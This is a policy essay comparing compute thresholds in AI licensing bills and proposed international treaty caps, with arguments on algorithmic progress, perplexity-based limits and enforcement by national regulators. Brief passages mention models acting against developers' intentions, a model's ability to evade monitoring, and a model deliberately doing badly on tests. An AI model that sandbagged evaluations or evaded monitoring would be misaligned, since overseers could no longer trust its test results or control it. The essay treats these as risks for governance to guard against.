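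The "stop button" and the "kill switch" came out about two months apart. Under each, officials watch for catastrophic risks and the government can halt development quickly. Neither text mentions the other. One proposal may have borrowed from the other, but they may also have been developed independently, because both came from campaigners who were openly worried about human extinction, and anyone with that worry would want a way to shut a project down.

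The reporting of hardware, which seems the most obvious case of borrowing, may not have come from Biden's order. He signed it only two days before the summit for which Miotti and Wasil had written their proposals, and declaring sites so that inspectors can look for undeclared ones is standard practice in arms control.

The national proposals seem to have taken the figure of 10^24 FLOP from the treaty drafts, if either borrowed it from the other. The certification plan and the cap treaty both used it in 2023, and it appeared in the domestic tiers of Gladstone and the Center for AI Policy only in 2024. thezvi complains that the number keeps showing up in such drafts. Miotti does give reasons for it, describing it as roughly the size of ChatGPT and citing forecasts that human-level AI could arrive within a few years.

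### From an international plan to national briefs

ControlAI's own work moved from the international level to the national one, from the worldwide cap of 2023 to the licensing briefs of 2025.

The later plan kept parts of the earlier one. The treaty's ban on superintelligence became a rule that no AI system may surpass human intelligence in general tasks, and the "kill switch" became a national board's power to order a model shut down.

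The briefs also turn international promises into national requirements. ControlAI would have applicants for a training license submit plans that match the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. It describes its list of forbidden capabilities as the "unacceptable risk thresholds" that governments agreed at Seoul to identify. The brief adds the enforcement that the Seoul agreement lacked, because a company that broke its promises could lose its license rather than only face embarrassment.

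### Provisions that stayed behind

The Center for AI Policy's bill protects whistleblowers, and Miotti would have every member country protect people who report illegal or dangerous AI development. Most of the other rules that govern a developer's dealings with its regulator, customers and victims have no counterpart in the 2023 cap treaty. This is to be expected, since the text is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which sets out governments' obligations to each other.

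The cap treaty's largest omission is liability, which the certification plan kept. Under the center's bill, as thezvi describes it, developers would face strict liability, a victim could collect the whole sum from any company that shared responsibility, and courts could add punitive damages. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework also included private rights of action, which let people sue for themselves, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework*.

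Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the cap, and its national regulator approves the safeguards. Criminals use the model to shut down hospitals in a neighboring country. The treaty lets the two governments consult each other, but it gives the hospitals no claim against the developer. The developer therefore has less reason to take precautions that its regulator did not require, which matters a good deal if regulators cannot reliably tell whether a model is safe. Member countries could pass their own liability laws, but developers in strict countries would then be at a disadvantage to those in lenient ones. A treaty can instead set common liability rules. The Vienna Convention of 1963, for example, makes nuclear plant operators strictly liable for accidents and requires them to have insurance or other funds to pay for the damage.

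The treaty also has no equivalent of the appeals in the center's bill. It covers only disputes between countries, which are to settle them by negotiation or other peaceful means. If a foreign government insisted that a run had reached 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP and the developer's own records showed 9.5 × 10^23, the developer would have to persuade its government to take up the matter. OpenAI could probably do that, but a small company might not be able to. Supporters of a cap may not mind the omission. thezvi thought the bill's appeals favored the wrong side, because they give a company several chances to win approval when the worst mistake would be to approve a dangerous model.

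The treaty kept the emergency provisions but dropped their time limits. Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, a reply to Neil Chilson's criticism of the bill, points out that the bill's emergency powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval. The treaty obliges governments to be able to stop a training run or withdraw a model, but it does not say how long either measure may last or what a developer must do to resume. A government could therefore use a temporary scare to close a company permanently, and other members would have no grounds under the treaty to object.

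Fees determine who pays for the inspectors. The center's bill would charge applicants, with exemptions for research, fast-track and open-source projects. thezvi thought any fee large enough to matter would be outrageous. The cap treaty leaves its agency to later negotiations and has no funding provisions. The IAEA depends mainly on contributions from its members, and an AI agency funded the same way would rely on the governments it inspected for its budget. A levy on large training runs would give the agency some independence, but the income from it would fall as the cap tightened.

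The treaty also has no fast track for specialized products. Its limits depend on the number of operations, regardless of a model's purpose, so a weather model above 10^21 FLOP would need safeguards and one above 10^24 would be illegal. This adds to the drawbacks of a low cap, which may be why Scher and colleagues later allowed for supervised exceptions.

Leaving out the fast track does close a loophole. Jules Robins, who read the center's bill at Mowshowitz's request, warned that a powerful model built for a narrow task could pick up broad abilities along the way. Predicting supply and demand well, for example, may require a model to forecast much of what happens in the world. An American agency could apply one definition of "narrow" to every applicant. Under a treaty, each government would judge its own companies and would be tempted to classify their largest models as narrow.

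## Whether a licensing threshold can serve as a treaty limit

A developer whose training run reached 10^24 FLOP would have to register under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, get a license under Trager and colleagues' sample standard, and stop under Miotti and Wasil's treaty. The three plans use the same threshold, but setting it at the wrong level would do much more damage under some than others.

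If the threshold is far too low, the bill makes some developers file plans and run monthly tests unnecessarily, whereas a treaty with the same limit keeps everyone from having the models. If the threshold is too high, the bill lets a dangerous model go unregistered, although a regulator may have other ways to catch it. The European Commission, for example, can move a model into its upper tier on evidence other than compute. A treaty cap that is too high permits the models it was meant to stop, and a worried government has to act alone or persuade the other members to lower the cap.

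Some simple algebra shows how large the difference can be. Let p be the chance that a model above the threshold causes a catastrophe, H the harm it would do, B the benefit lost if nobody may build it, c the cost of a review and d the chance that the review catches a dangerous model. Leaving aside safe models that the review wrongly blocks:

a review is worthwhile if p × d × H > c

a ban is worthwhile if p × H > B

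In a hypothetical case, a review costs $5 million and catches half of all dangerous models, a model is worth $5 billion to society, and a catastrophe does $1 trillion of damage. The review is worthwhile if more than one model in 100,000 is dangerous, while a ban is worthwhile only if more than one in 200 is. A legislator could therefore defend a licensing threshold with an estimated risk 500 times lower than a ban would require.

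Supporters of a cap can dispute two of these figures. If the catastrophe is human extinction, H is so large that even a tiny chance of it justifies a ban. If no test can detect a dangerous model, d is close to zero and the review is a waste of money. Scher and colleagues argue both points. But neither argument determines where the cap should be, and supporters cannot take the number from a licensing bill whose drafters chose a low threshold because false alarms were cheap.

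False alarms do little harm only if the duties are light. In the earlier example, a 60-day wait for a training permit cost a startup $5.2 million, more than two-thirds of the price of its training run. A slow licensing agency can therefore make a low threshold almost as damaging to a small company as a ban.

### What each figure triggers

The table sorts the main proposals and rules by the duty that begins at each compute threshold. The second column shows Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, divided by that threshold.

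| FLOP | Grok 4 used | Monitor or notify | License or proof of safeguards | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 500,000 times as much | | Draft treaty of 2023 | |
| 10^22 | 50,000 times | | MIRI's agreement: approval by inspectors | |
| 10^23 | 5,000 times | Biden's order, for biological models; EU's lower tier | | MIRI's agreement, for further training of existing models |
| 10^24 | 500 times | Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill | Trager and colleagues' sample standard | Draft treaty of 2023; MIRI's agreement |
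| 10^25 | 50 times | EU's upper tier; Aguirre's plan | *A Narrow Path*; ControlAI's briefs | Gladstone AI's sample tiers |
| 10^26 | 5 times | Biden's order | Romney framework, for release | |

*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP. The thresholds in proposed bans on training new models therefore range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of 1,000, even though the drafters all worry about roughly the same danger.

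It is hard to say where the leading models of 2026 fall in the table. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts them at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. But on December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many of them considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, adds that this figure includes training after the main run.

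A reply to that post points out that Anthropic was describing most of the Claude models it released in 2026, so the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute. Even so, many models at or near the frontier seem to be below the threshold in Biden's order. Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note by Ethan Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). Capabilities have since grown much more than one would expect from that threshold.

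A cap at 10^24 would have prohibited nearly all of these models, and one at 10^27 might have prohibited none. A cap at 10^26 would have stopped Grok 4 but allowed most of the year's Claude models, without any finding that Grok 4 was more dangerous.

### How quickly better algorithms weaken a limit

As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability. If the number falls by a constant factor each year, the time it takes to fall from one level to another is:

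years = log(old compute ÷ new compute) ÷ log(yearly factor)

With a threefold improvement each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today takes 10^24 after log(100) ÷ log(3), or about 4.2 years.

In 2026, Barnett cited a range of threefold to sixtyfold for the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given ability. A hundredfold fall, from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP, would take about four years at the low end of that range and about 1.1 years at the high end. The drafters of a treaty that bans training above 10^26 FLOP therefore cannot know how long the ban might keep an ability out of reach of a 10^24 FLOP run.

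GPT-4 used 20 times as much compute as the 2023 treaty's cap allowed. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, a developer could have trained an equally capable model within the cap about 2.7 years later. If it improved sixtyfold a year, this would have taken about nine months. These rates reflect conditions in which companies freely train large models and learn from them, so they might be lower under a strict treaty. MIRI's proposed ban on research into more efficient training is meant to ensure that they are.

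Small sites become more important as the compute needed for a given ability falls. A site just small enough not to need ControlAI's compute license would take nearly 80 years to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilization, but less than ten months to reach 10^24. An ability that only large data centers can produce today could come within reach of an unlicensed site. This is backslashN's worry about Anthropic's disclosure. Some plans for an international agreement assume that governments can safely let companies publish better algorithms, because they would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. That assumption fails sooner if frontier models take less compute to train.

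Falling prices do not belong in this formula. A customer may pay much less for an answer of a given quality because chips have become cheaper, the company has cut its profit margin, or a smaller model now produces it. If chip rental prices halve, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs half as much but still counts as 10^24 FLOP under a treaty. More developers can then afford to reach the limit, which makes inspection harder, but the models just below it are no more capable than before.

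### What a count of training operations misses

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming, and software rewards successful attempts. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 were about equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general measure of capability and o3 scored 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

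A rule can count the operations used after pre-training, as the AI Act does when it includes fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler preferred to count only pre-training, which made sense in 2024, when everything else usually added about 1 percent, but would be a poor choice for a cap now. The largest pre-training run also no longer reliably produces the most capable model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for the model before it. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP if it had followed the pattern of earlier releases.

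Even a complete count of training leaves out the computing a model uses to answer questions. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 uses about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If its operator lets it write a million tokens of reasoning on a hard problem instead of a thousand, the answer takes 1,000 times as much computing, but the training total remains 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's o1 and o3 reason at length before they answer, which accounts for part of their lead over GPT-4o. Aguirre's cap is the only one described earlier that also limits how fast a system can run.

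Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, passes on some of the larger model's abilities at little cost. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples from its much larger ones. To see why this matters for a cap, take a small model with 7 billion parameters and 5 billion tokens of such examples:

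6 × (7 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^9) ≈ 2 × 10^20 FLOP

That is a fifth of the lowest threshold in the table, on top of the compute the small model had already used. Aguirre's rule adds the larger model's compute to the total, but an inspector can apply it only if they know where the examples came from. If someone collected them through an ordinary customer account, the small model's developer has a strong reason not to disclose it.

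Developers can also divide a run among several sites. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, using groups of eight H100 chips on three continents. By the usual approximation, the run took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, six times the level at which MIRI's agreement would require inspectors' approval. Each group had half as many chips as the agreement allows outside monitored facilities. The model was far smaller than frontier models, and slow connections between sites make larger runs harder, but inspectors who search only for large buildings would miss runs like this one.

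These gaps do less harm to a licensing system than to a treaty, because a regulator can add other grounds for review, such as test results or the number of users. If a treaty added such grounds, governments would have to agree on whether a particular model was dangerous, and the main attraction of a compute cap was that it avoided that argument.

### Who may change the number

Licensing thresholds and treaty limits both need regular revision, and domestic bodies can generally act faster. The Commerce Department could have replaced the thresholds in Biden's order on its own. The agency proposed by the Center for AI Policy could have put an urgent new threshold into effect without waiting for Congress to review it. The European Commission needs a delegated act, which takes three to six months to come into effect. Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty leaves revisions to a conference of member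 states that meets at least once a year.

California may soon revise its limits more often than any of them. In November 2026, a state report recommended creating a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A bill introduced the following month would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI companies can devote to it. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*.

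The table shows how much the compute needed for a given ability would fall while each body waits to act.

| Who revises the limit | Interval or delay | Fall at threefold a year | Fall at sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's emergency services office, under the bill | 3 months | 1.3-fold | 2.8-fold |
| European Commission | 3 to 6 months | 1.3- to 1.7-fold | 2.8- to 7.7-fold |
| Conference of states, under the 2023 treaty | Up to 12 months | 3-fold | 60-fold |

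An annual conference could revise the limit often enough to keep up with the slower rate. At the faster rate, a model that needed 10^24 FLOP to train just after one meeting would need less than 2 × 10^22 by the next, so the limit that members had been enforcing would no longer prevent its training.

A regulator that can change a threshold quickly may not do so. The Commission, for example, had not changed its threshold by mid-2026. States would find it even harder to agree on a change. Countries with leading companies would probably resist a lower cap, and those without might resist a higher one. Deadlock would gradually loosen the cap, because the models that can be trained within a fixed compute limit become more capable over time. Drafters could instead make the cap fall automatically, say to a third of its level every year, unless the members voted to keep it. That would put pressure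 on the countries that want to train larger models, which are also the ones whose participation matters most.

### Should thresholds rise or fall?

The dispute over a federal safety bill in the fall of 2026 shows how differently people interpret the same compute threshold. The draft, written by Anthropic, treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. In an October 17 post, Sacks asked whether that was still the frontier and warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the end of November, he added that the costs could give better-funded companies an advantage over smaller ones.

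By this reasoning, a threshold should rise with the largest training runs. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $12.5 million at the chip price used earlier, which a well-funded startup can afford. If Congress means to regulate only a handful of leading companies, a fixed threshold will cover more and more developers outside that group.

The argument for lowering thresholds is that training a dangerous model may take less compute each year. If 10^25 FLOP was enough to produce a worrying model in 2024, a third as much may be enough a year later, however much compute the largest companies are using by then. Anthropic's disclosure also makes Sacks's position harder to defend, because if Congress raised the threshold to 10^27 FLOP, where Sacks places the frontier, it would probably exempt most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

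A licensing law can give both sides some of what they want. Congress could keep a low compute threshold but apply the heavier duties only to companies that spend more than $1 billion on research, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. A separate test for dangerous capabilities could catch a small company with an unusually dangerous model.

A treaty cap cannot follow the frontier as a licensing threshold can. If every country obeys a cap of 10^25 FLOP, there will be no larger runs to justify raising it. Members would need some other reason, such as a better way to test or control models. Algorithmic progress can still justify lowering the cap, because algorithms can improve even if nobody trains a larger model. Unless safety research succeeds, then, the reasons for changing the cap will favor lowering it, while companies and their governments will nearly always push to raise it.

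Some researchers would limit how much companies spend on making AI more capable, instead of the size of each training run. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count too many activities than too few, the opposite of what one would want from a ban on individual models. If a regulator wrongly classifies a safety experiment as capabilities work, the experiment uses up part of the company's allowance but can still go ahead. This kind of limit therefore tolerates errors better than a cap on training runs, but it requires inspectors to know what a company's chips are doing, not only how many operations they have performed.

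### OpenAI's perplexity proposal and Anthropic's reply

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far their systems may exceed human ability. Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in ability. The proposed measure came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had argued eight days earlier for measuring models by perplexity (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

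Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of:

−log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 100 percent would have a loss of zero. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives Pachocki's figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability for the correct token rose from about 37 percent to 40 percent and then 47 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50 percent.

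Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a "common limit" until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a specific milestone. This cap is conditional, much like the halt in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, but companies would adopt it voluntarily and no official body would enforce it.

Perplexity has one large advantage over compute as the basis for a limit. If a developer finds an algorithm that trains an equally good model with a tenth of the operations, the developer can stay well under a compute cap, but the model still reaches a perplexity limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. Treaty members would not need to tighten a perplexity limit each year to keep up with better training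 methods.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives the details.

Kaplan first objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3 because GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, even though it scores lower on Anthropic's capability measure (137, compared with 149 for o3). Kaplan also thinks a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. If a limit restricts only pre-training, companies will work more on reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that act against their developers'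 intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates the objection that a perplexity limit can be gamed with a hypothetical model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, and because −log(0) is infinite, its perplexity is infinite too, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once but might miss a subtler one, such as an unusual choice of training data.

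Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Suppose one company splits a passage into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.80 per token, and another splits it into 2,000 with an average of 0.52. The total loss is 1,040 in both cases, so the two models predict the passage equally well, but only the second appears to have crossed a limit of 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026) raises this problem in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters rather than tokens would solve it, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily assemble a shared set of test passages.

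Larsen and colleagues are more worried about discoveries that companies make but are not allowed to use. If training methods improve threefold during a one-year halt, a company that then breaks the agreement can immediately train as though it had three times as many chips. Someone could also steal the new methods. They would therefore also limit research on algorithms, as MIRI's agreement would. They also think further reinforcement learning on existing pre-trained models may be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal, because a flawed first standard would slow development and companies could improve it later.

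Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Together these would indicate danger much better than training compute does. But outsiders can check training compute without seeing the model. To measure perplexity or any of Kaplan's additions, inspectors would have to test the model, and its developer would want it to do badly. An American regulator could demand such access from OpenAI or Anthropic, but Chinese inspectors seem much less likely to get it, so a treaty may have to keep using training compute even after national regulators have found a better measure.

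## Whether national regulators would enforce an international limit

When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission closes an unsafe reactor, a utility loses money, but the government gives up nothing it badly wants. A treaty limit on training compute would put regulators in a harder position, because their own country's military, intelligence services or industry ministry might want the model they are supposed to stop.

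Some simple algebra shows when a government would be tempted to look away. Let V be the value it places on the forbidden model, p the chance that the model causes a catastrophe at home and L the harm that would do. Let q be the chance that other countries find out in time, and S what their response would cost. A government that considers only its own interests breaks the limit if:

V > p × L + q × S

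Suppose training a model above the international limit is worth $5 billion to a small country, which would lose $20 billion in trade if other countries found out. Ignoring the risk of catastrophe, any chance of detection above 25 percent would deter the country. A great power might value the same model at $500 billion and stand to lose $300 billion. Even certain detection would not deter that government unless it also feared the model.

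The licensing bills of 2023 and 2024 did not have to solve the problem of getting national regulators to enforce an international limit. A government can send the police to a company's data center, but nobody can use police to make the United States or China comply.

### *A Narrow Path* and Chinese politics

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* would let national regulators stop a training run, permanently revoke a license, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. A 2025 critique identified four assumptions in the plan that might not hold given the way China is governed.

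The plan assumes that regulators can have "adequate independence from political decision-making". China tried a regulator like this for electricity in the early 2000s, but the government folded it into its National Energy Administration in 2013. The critique also cites Ant Group, a payments company whose stock market listing regulators halted in November 2020, days before trading was due to start and shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them in public. China's main AI regulators also tend to enforce their rules in campaigns that follow political priorities. Under pressure, such a regulator might first overlook a slightly underreported training run and later a model that had deliberately done badly on its tests.

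The Ant case also shows that China's government has the power to enforce a compute limit against a company, since it stopped Ant's enormous share sale almost overnight. It is unclear whether the government would use that power if its leaders wanted the company's model.

The plan also assumes that local officials will carry out national policy. Local leaders in China advance by attracting investment and increasing growth. During a national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement to protect local industry. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. Local governments also benefit from AI companies and data centers, such as the speech-recognition company iFlytek in Anhui and the cloud computing centers in Guizhou. To count chips, inspectors have to visit particular buildings,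 and local officials could warn the owners or delay the visit.

Another assumption is that companies will partly police themselves through compliance staff and review boards, as Western drug companies do because they fear lawsuits. The critique's counterexample is the retailer Pinduoduo, whose app exploited flaws in Android to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps. Its internal overseers were too weak to prevent this. An AI developer with similarly weak oversight could buy smuggled chips, or train several models below the threshold and combine them. The gain from combining models is uncertain, but smuggled chips would also help with an ordinary training run.

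The plan deals too late with the possibility that a government will change its mind after signing. China still struggles to make the most advanced chips in large numbers, so losing access to foreign ones would hurt it. As its own chipmakers improve, that penalty for breaking the limit will shrink. If China or the United States then began to support a project that evaded the rules, the other would probably do the same.

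The critique leaves open the possibility of an agreement with China. It recommends requiring regulators to be competent and keep verifiable records, rather than to be independent. Civil nuclear power already works this way, with IAEA inspectors working alongside Chinese agencies that belong to Party-led ministries. Training and equipping local officials would give outsiders a polite way to observe them. Members could also offer chips, market access and leading roles in joint projects from the start, before any country is tempted to leave.

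The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks because China is a recognized nuclear-weapon state, and the IAEA inspects only civilian facilities that China has offered for inspection. The arrangement shows that Chinese agencies can work with foreign inspectors, but not that they would help enforce a limit on something their government wanted.

### The same doubts about other governments

Much of this applies outside China. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, most American regulators have had little protection from political pressure either. American states use tax breaks to compete for data centers. France and Germany both had promising AI companies to protect when they opposed binding EU rules for AI models.

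The main difference is that Western governments would find it harder than China's to hide a violation. An American official who ignored an illegal training run would risk exposure by employees, newspapers or hostile committees in Congress, although secrecy laws would cover a military project in either country. American courts also protect companies from regulators, and a developer could challenge a treaty limit on free-speech grounds, which a Chinese developer could not realistically do. A violation is therefore more likely to be exposed in the United States, but China may be quicker to stop one once its leaders decide to.

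### What lists of deficient countries achieve

Trager and colleagues based their certification plan partly on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to combat money laundering. FATF evaluates each country about once a decade. A country with serious weaknesses that agrees to fix them goes on the gray list. One that does not cooperate may go on the black list, and FATF then calls on other countries to apply extra checks or, in the worst cases, cut banking ties. *International cooperation* (2026), by the Finnish regulator FIN-FSA, lists North Korea, Iran and Myanmar as the countries on the black list in October 2026.

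Gray-listing carries no formal penalty, but Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that markets still penalize listed countries, because banks and investors treat the list as a warning and take their money elsewhere.

Researchers disagree about how much gray-listing reduces capital inflows. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and estimated a reduction of 7.6 percent of GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, used more detailed data and tried to separate the effect of the listing from the effect of what investors had already learned during the evaluation. They found a drop of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, which is $325 million to $650 million each quarter for a country with an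 annual GDP of $100 billion. After a country leaves the list, it recovers only 40 to 70 percent of what it lost, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) called the evidence for such effects "mixed at best". They later compared listing with four measures of financial flows, including foreign direct investment and cross-border bank liabilities, and found no statistically significant relationship with any. Banks already check many other lists and can buy detailed risk profiles of individual customers, so FATF's listing of a whole country may give them little new information. Case-Ruchala and Nance suggest that governments comply partly because they expect a financial penalty that may not exist.

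Most governments that FATF publicly identifies go on to make reforms, whatever their reasons. By October 2024 FATF had reviewed 137 countries and jurisdictions and publicly identified 112, of which 85 had made the necessary reforms and left the process, according to *Black and grey lists* by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence agency. Iran has not completed most of the action plan it received in 2016. Changing a law is also easier than changing practice. Lagarda and Verastegui measured financial flows and do not claim that listing reduces money laundering, and they cite research arguing that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. A certified AI regulator could likewise have an excellent licensing law but rarely refuse a licence.

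These studies reveal little about how a great power would respond. Kida and Paetzold left China out because of its size and other unusual features, and Lagarda and Verastegui found the losses mainly in emerging and developing economies.

In 2016, evaluators from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) criticized the United States for letting people hide behind anonymous companies. Congress later passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to tell the Treasury Department who owned them. FATF then raised the American rating on this point to "largely compliant", partly because of the new law, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. After receiving this credit, the United States dropped most of the law. The Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership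 Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026).

The next evaluation came out on December 1, 2026, based on a visit the previous March. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) reports that FATF found gaps in corporate transparency in an otherwise mature and highly capable system. Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026) reports that the United States was rated "Low" for ownership transparency and went into enhanced follow-up. Enhanced follow-up means reporting more often and is much milder than gray-listing.

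FATF suspended Russia's membership on February 24, 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, and the suspension still stands (FATF 2026). But FATF has not put Russia on its black list. It can therefore criticize powerful countries, and even suspend one, but it has imposed its harshest measures on much weaker ones.

### Air safety ratings and the country that issues them

Aviation has a stronger penalty. The US Federal Aviation Administration has run its own assessments of other countries since 1992, alongside the audits by the International Civil Aviation Organization. If a country fails the US assessment, its airlines may keep existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones.

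In 2015 ICAO publicly flagged serious safety concerns about Thailand's regulator, and the FAA downgraded the country that December. ICAO removed its flag in 2017, but Thailand did not regain the top FAA rating until 2025. Mexico, which depends much more on flights to the United States, lost its top rating in May 2021, changed its aviation law and regained the rating in September 2023. The pressure seems to have worked in both cases, although it took between two and ten years. But neither government wanted unsafe airlines. They lacked trained inspectors and adequate laws, and the FAA rating gave them a reason to fix both problems.

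The FAA's oversight of Boeing is closer to the problem an AI treaty would face. The agency had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash and many other countries followed, but the FAA waited until March 13, two days after China. The FAA had one of the best reputations of any regulator in the world, yet it had been too lenient with its country's leading manufacturer, and the international audits had not prevented this.

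Regulators can keep a dangerous foreign plane out of their country's airspace, but they would have no such control over a dangerous AI model that a foreign company used only inside its own laboratory.

### Why AI would be harder

Both systems can keep working without one member. If one of the 137 jurisdictions that FATF has reviewed ignores the rules, banks elsewhere still check their customers. But most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, so a limit that either country ignored would lose most of its purpose. Other members would therefore hesitate to expel either country, and both governments would know that.

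The precedents also exclude military activity. ICAO's founding convention does not apply to military aircraft, and the certification plan covers only civilian AI. This exclusion does little harm in aviation, since an air force with poor safety standards mainly endangers its own crews, but a military laboratory that trained a model above the limit would defeat the treaty's aim.

AI development also moves much faster than the process meant to check it. FATF published its last two evaluations of the United States ten years apart, but the 50,000-chip data center in the Norvania example could pass 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. One completed run may be enough to break a compute cap irreversibly, whereas a country can spend years repairing its aviation oversight while its airlines keep flying.

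Model weights don't have to pass through an airport or a bank, so they are harder to stop at a border than airliners or most international payments. A developer can also rent chips in another country. Its own regulator then has no data center to inspect, and the host country's regulator sees only a foreign customer.

### What a developer's reports can show

Under Miotti and Wasil's treaty, governments would declare their large concentrations of hardware, and much of that information would have to come from companies. National licenses would also produce information about planned training runs, test results and security measures. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, considers how far an outsider could rely on such claims. The board thinks outsiders can verify, now or soon, how much computing power a developer has, where it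 is and how the developer divides it between training and use. Outsiders could also check the origin of training data and whether the developer followed agreed safety tests.

The board warns that self-reporting cannot replace external verification. An honest report describes only the chips and runs that a developer chose to declare. It also cannot show what goes on inside a model, because even the developer cannot be sure of that with current methods.

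Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^26 FLOP, and a developer reports that it ran the 10,000 chips from the earlier examples for 290 days. An inspector confirms both figures. At full speed the chips would have performed about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the result depends on their utilization. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for its largest Llama 3 model:

2.5 × 10^26 × 0.38 ≈ 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP

2.5 × 10^26 × 0.43 ≈ 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP

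If the low estimate of a developer's compute use is within the treaty's limit and the high estimate exceeds it, an inspector needs detailed logs from the developer or the data center to determine whether the developer complied. A national regulator could demand those logs, but it would have a reason to accept the low estimate if its government wanted the model.

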